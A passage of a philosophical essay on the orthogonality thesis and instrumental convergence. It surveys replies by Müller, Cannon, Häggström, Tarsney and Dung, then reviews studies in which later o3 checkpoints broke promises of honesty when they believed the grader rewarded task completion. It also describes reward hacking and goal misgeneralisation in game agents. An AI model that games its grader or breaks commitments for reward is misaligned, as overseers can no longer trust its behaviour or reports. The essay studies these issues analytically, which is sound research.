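Bostrom could try using instrumental intelligence in both premises. Müller and Cannon reply that we already have programs with superhuman instrumental intelligence, such as the Go program AlphaGo, and that these are harmless because they have no information about anything beyond the board. To be dangerous, a Go program would have to think outside the game. It might realise that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that a machine could have these thoughts but could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

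The alternative is to use general intelligence in both premises. Bostrom would then have to explain why a superintelligence that can reflect on its goals would keep a goal like making paperclips. Müller and Cannon consider four possibilities:

- It is unable to reflect on its goals.
- It is able to reflect on them but would not do so.
- It would reflect on them but never revise them.
- It would revise them but still not act on the new ones.

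They reject all four, because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. The human example shows that a general intelligence can do these things, but not that all of them would. The orthogonality thesis requires only that some possible superintelligence would keep its paperclip goal, and facts about humans cannot rule that out.

### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since otherwise it would lack an ability humans have. He also agrees that it would act on any revised goal, because an AI's goal is by definition whatever it acts to achieve. He is unsure how often it would reflect on its final goals, and suspects this might depend on its design.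 His main claim is that it would rarely or never revise them.

Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximiser to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It has not changed its goal yet, so it still compares the two goals by how many paperclips it would make if it pursued each one. Keeping its current goal would nearly always lead to more paperclips, so even a brilliant machine that reflected on its final goal would nearly always keep it.

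Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maximiser and can read its goals from its source code. The captor orders the paperclip maximiser to adopt ecosystem preservation as its final goal. It threatens to smash the paperclip maximiser and destroy every paperclip it comes across if the machine refuses, and promises to make and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Sweden's highest mountain, Kebnekaise, if it obeys. The paperclip maximiser expects far more paperclips if it obeys, so it rewrites its goal, much like the weak machine in Miller and colleagues' example that changed its goals to win its programmers' trust.

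Häggström treats the Go program's supposedly missing thoughts similarly. A superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing all humans has negative utility. If "utility" means games won, the claim is false when killing all humans leaves the number of wins unchanged, and an intelligent machine should reject it. If "utility" means pleasure minus suffering, the machine can accept the claim without caring. Häggström therefore answers the charge of arbitrariness by saying that the machine can have all these thoughts, but only some give it a reason to act. Dung likewise distinguishes being able to reconsider a goal from having a motive to change it.

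This seems a good answer to the charge that the argument is invalid. A machine can look beyond the Go board for better ways of winning without coming to care whether winning matters. Müller and Cannon are right that both kinds of thought may use the same ability, but the orthogonality thesis is about the machine's goals.

It is less clear that real AIs will resemble Häggström's paperclip maximiser, which has one precise goal and knows exactly what that goal is. People often have several vague, conflicting goals, and reflection can change which of them they care about most. Häggström regards this as a sign of human confusion, not of greater intelligence. But if an AI's goals were similarly muddled, they might not settle whether it should accept a proposed change to them, and reflection could alter them. Philosophers also dispute whether a rational agent must try to keep its goals, and *A timing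 problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) denies that it must. Häggström's reply also mostly fails, as he accepts, if the objection from moral knowledge succeeds.

Even if a superintelligence revised its goals, people would be safe only if it did so in time and in the right direction. Müller and Cannon do not assume it would. They think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, and that a superintelligence might come to accept them, though it might not need to harm anyone to bring this about.

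## Whether the thesis shows that bad goals are likely

### Possible goals and easy goals

Bostrom's argument for catastrophe depends on a claim about which goals the first superintelligence will probably have, and the orthogonality thesis does not supply one. Bostrom acknowledges this in the fourth footnote of his 2012 article, where he explains that the thesis is about logical possibility. He writes that it does not imply that it would be "practically easy" to give a superintelligence "some arbitrary or human-respecting final goal". Making paperclips might therefore be a hard goal to instil, as might promoting human welfare.

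A few pages earlier in the article, Bostrom separately claims, without argument, that simple goals are easier to build in than humane ones. His reason is presumably that a programmer can define the digits of pi in a few lines of code, while nobody can write down everything that people care about. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* uses shopping to illustrate the difficulty. Even a buyer who considered only 24 criteria would have to give a product's elegance a number and decide whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or only one and a half times. The product's overall value also might not be a simple sum of its scores.

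This supports Bostrom's claim if programmers have to write an AI's goals by hand. But developers now build their most capable systems by training large language models, programs that predict text, on vast amounts of human writing. These models learn a good deal about human values without anyone listing them. Turning such a model into a system whose only goal is to calculate pi may not be easier than turning it into a fairly decent assistant. The claim about simple goals could therefore be false even if the orthogonality thesis is true.

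How easy something is to build is also a poor guide to whether people will build it. A car is easier to make without brakes, but manufacturers fit brakes because they want to sell cars. Few developers want to build a paperclip maximiser. The more serious worry is that they will try to give an AI a humane goal, fail, and not notice.

### Three claims that share a name

Some readers treat the thesis as if it were already a forecast. The essayist Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, recalls writing an earlier essay to argue that the thesis "held no weight", at a time when many people seemed to base predictions of doom on it. The earlier essay separated three claims:

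- Almost any goal could accompany high intelligence, so a superintelligence would not necessarily be friendly.
- There is a substantial chance that a superintelligence will be unfriendly.
- Intelligence tells us almost nothing about an agent's goals, so a superintelligence will almost certainly be unfriendly.

Arepo complained that people defend the first claim and then rely on the second or third. The name encourages this, because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

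Suppose 999 of 1,000 possible designs for a superintelligence would harm us. That proportion stays the same whatever developers do, but the chance of harm depends on how they choose a design. If they choose at random, it is 99.9%. If their methods find the harmless design 99 times in 100, it is 1%. The orthogonality thesis is true in both cases.

The third claim also contains a weak inference. If intelligence were unrelated to goals, superintelligent AIs would have bad goals as often as less intelligent ones. If nine in ten ordinary systems had goals we liked, so would nine in ten superintelligent ones. To conclude that disaster is almost certain, we would also have to assume that an AI's goals are like a random draw from a vast range of possible goals, very few of which are good for us.

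Arepo ran two small polls on how people in the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, understood the thesis. In one, 14 of 16 respondents said it implied no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. Some of them may have meant only that neither logically implies the other, which is close to the first claim. In the other poll, worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility, but an early commenter had called the statistical option clearly false, which probably discouraged others from choosing it. Arepo guessed that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who knew the thesis took it to mean that intelligence and goals are independent, and the polls could hardly support a narrower range.

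Some of the most pessimistic writers on AI distinguish the orthogonality thesis from the claim that bad goals are likely. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods. They list the claim that it is "very likely to pursue the wrong goals" as a separate point.

### What possibility does to the burden of proof

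A defender of Bostrom can reply that the possibility of bad goals is enough to shift the burden of proof. If high intelligence guaranteed good goals, developers could make an AI more intelligent and trust it to behave well. Without that guarantee, they need some other reason to think it safe. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has asked why we should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space without a specific reason. One specific reason is that developers are trying to give AI good goals, but they would still have to show that their methods work.

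*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) gives the orthogonality thesis a modest role. Suppose agents with most possible goals tend to seek power. Because intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, training a very capable agent doesn't ensure that it will care about human welfare or dislike power. If it is also hard to give an agent the values we want, we should not be extremely confident before deploying it that we have removed its tendency to seek power.

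Someone who is 95% sure that an AI is safe can accept this conclusion and still refuse to switch it on, because a 5% chance of catastrophe is far too high. The thesis therefore matters even to people who think bad goals are unlikely. It implies that an AI's intelligence alone doesn't justify setting the chance of bad goals at zero, but it doesn't establish whether that chance is 5% or 0.005%.

Tarsney also works out what we can predict about an agent whose goals we don't know. He represents its goals by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1, and assumes the function is random and favours no outcome in advance. The agent takes the option with the highest expected utility, breaking ties at random. It has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities over outcomes.

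Suppose one path lets the agent choose between outcomes A and B, while another lets it choose between A, B and C. There is a 1/3 chance that the agent likes C best, in which case it takes the second path. Otherwise both paths are equally good, and it takes the second path half the time. The total chance that it takes the second, more powerful path is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3.

Most real choices involve giving something up, and then the prediction can fail. Imagine four possible outcomes and two paths:

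- On the first path, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and each of the other three then has a probability of 1/3.
- On the second, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, and each of the others then has a probability of 1/6.

An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers the first path, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one of the four outcomes prefers the second, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. Without knowing something about an agent's goals, we can't say which path it is more likely to choose. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still reliably predict which one such an agent will favour.

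He thinks convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. That fits the scenario in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, where one AI can dominate the world, but fits less well if AIs have many rivals and seeking power is risky.

The random goals in this model represent our ignorance, not how companies train AI. Tarsney says he has given no argument that the goals of real AIs will be close to random. For all he has shown, real AIs might predictably be benign or have little interest in power. The burden-of-proof argument therefore counts against certainty that a superintelligence would be safe, but it doesn't support certainty that it would be unsafe.

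Arepo has since criticised instrumental convergence too, arguing that its definition is murky and probably beyond repair. On the best reading Arepo can find, it predicts AI behaviour much worse than a good general model should. The first complaint seems too strong, since Tarsney had already given exact definitions, but Tarsney's result about rankings lends some support to the second. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues more narrowly that none of the leading defences establishes a version of the convergence thesis strong enough to show that AI may disempower humanity by seeking power. If Thorstad is right, we have less reason to fear a machine whose only goal is to calculate pi, though such a machine would still be possible.

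### Whether abilities bring values with them

If intelligence and good values tend to develop together, bad goals could be possible but rare. In a 2020 argument that Dung discusses, the philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to what matters morally and learning to respond to other features of the world depend on each other. His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If the connection is deep enough, moral sensitivity might be hard to remove from a highly intelligent system without damaging its ability to solve problems.

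Railton's view is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because he does not say that every superintelligence must be moral. Dung grants that the view still conflicts with the spirit of the thesis, since it would make an immoral superintelligence unlikely. Dung replies that a superintelligence, like the amoralist professor, could understand morality without caring about it. A superintelligence that wanted only paperclips would have no reason to adopt better values.

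This reply seems incomplete because it starts with a machine that already wants only paperclips, whereas Railton asks what a machine would come to want while learning. But his evidence comes from humans, who share a brain design and a long childhood among other people. It is hard to know how much of the connection would hold in a machine that learned differently.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* makes a similar argument about language models. It begins with the frame problem, which is that no agent can examine everything that might be relevant to a decision. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2000 forms. Organisms cope because their values direct their attention to what matters, such as food and danger, while language models predict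 plausible continuations of text. The paper argues that models absorb the values of the people who wrote that text along with their knowledge. On this view, a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest using human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

The paper concludes that the orthogonality thesis "does not apply" to language models, but its chess example is evidence against this conclusion. Chess programs beat every human player without examining 10^88 sequences, by estimating which positions are likely to lead to checkmate. An intelligent agent needs a way to ignore most possibilities, but its own goal can provide one without human values.

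The argument is more convincing as a claim about likelihood. A model trained on human writing probably does start closer to human values than a random agent. But human writing also includes fraud, cruelty and villains' plans, and the paper accepts that developers must train models to refuse harmful requests and that users can sometimes bypass this training. It also warns that forcing a model to maximise one measure would encourage it to exploit loopholes. Further training could therefore undo some of the advantage.

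### Rewards and the goals they produce

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Dung argues that developers can train a system this way to excel at almost any reward function, even one as simple as a video-game score. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because this earns more points than playing as the designers intended. These systems are very good at pointless behaviour, which suggests that skill does not depend on having sensible goals.

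Dung admits that the argument has several limits. It requires that the reward not be too rare. Suppose a task has 20 steps with ten options at each, and the system earns a reward only if it gets every step right. Acting at random, it would succeed about once in 10^20 attempts, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. Dung also leaves open whether many different reward functions could each teach a system the wide range of real-world abilities that a superintelligence needs. If only some could, that would indirectly limit the goals a superintelligence might have, much as Railton suggests. It is also unclear whether the argument extends to other kinds of training. Some philosophers deny that a system trained only on examples with correct answers can have goals at all.

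A further difficulty is that Dung treats the reward function as the system's final goal, using a thin notion of "goal" that requires only a certain pattern of behaviour. A system can score well in training while pursuing something else. In one well-known case, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right of the level instead. So we can't tell from the reward function alone what a system will pursue once its circumstances change. Being able to train an AI towards almost any reward is also not a reason to expect developers to choose a bad one. Dung himself says that his argument does not show how hard it is to give an advanced AI good goals on purpose.

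### What training has favoured so far

Researchers have begun to measure which tendencies training produces. One possible tendency is reward-seeking, in which a model does whatever it predicts its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, will reward. If the grader rewards honesty, an honest model and a reward-seeking model will both behave honestly, so nobody can tell them apart by watching them.

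Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

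| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the first condition, the later version broke its promise about as often as it had before reading the documents. But when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it nearly always kept its promise. Its honesty seems to have depended heavily on what it thought would score well.

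Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in 14 coding evaluations, where the conflict was over trivial matters such as which quotation marks to use. Later versions sided more with the grader, but their choices changed less when the conflict was between two other parties. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to the documents in general. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

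A plausible explanation is that working out what the grader wants helps with nearly every task. If a model trains on ten kinds of task, a habit that helps with all ten gets far more chances to earn a reward than a trick that helps with only one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Such measurements could help test qualitative arguments like this one.

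These findings bear on how likely bad goals are, but they could not refute the orthogonality thesis. Even if every version of o3 had kept its promises, another training run could still have produced a model that broke them, and the thesis requires only that such an agent could exist. To forecast an AI's goals, we would need to know how often a particular kind of training produces a particular goal. The findings are only indirect evidence of this, because Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that has the grader's approval as a final goal from one that seeks approval as a way to avoid being modified.

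Not all training seems to have this effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Training can also encourage good traits. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, followed up an OpenAI report that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved models' behaviour on a range of other alignment tests. They reproduced the main results on the open model gpt-oss-20b, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.
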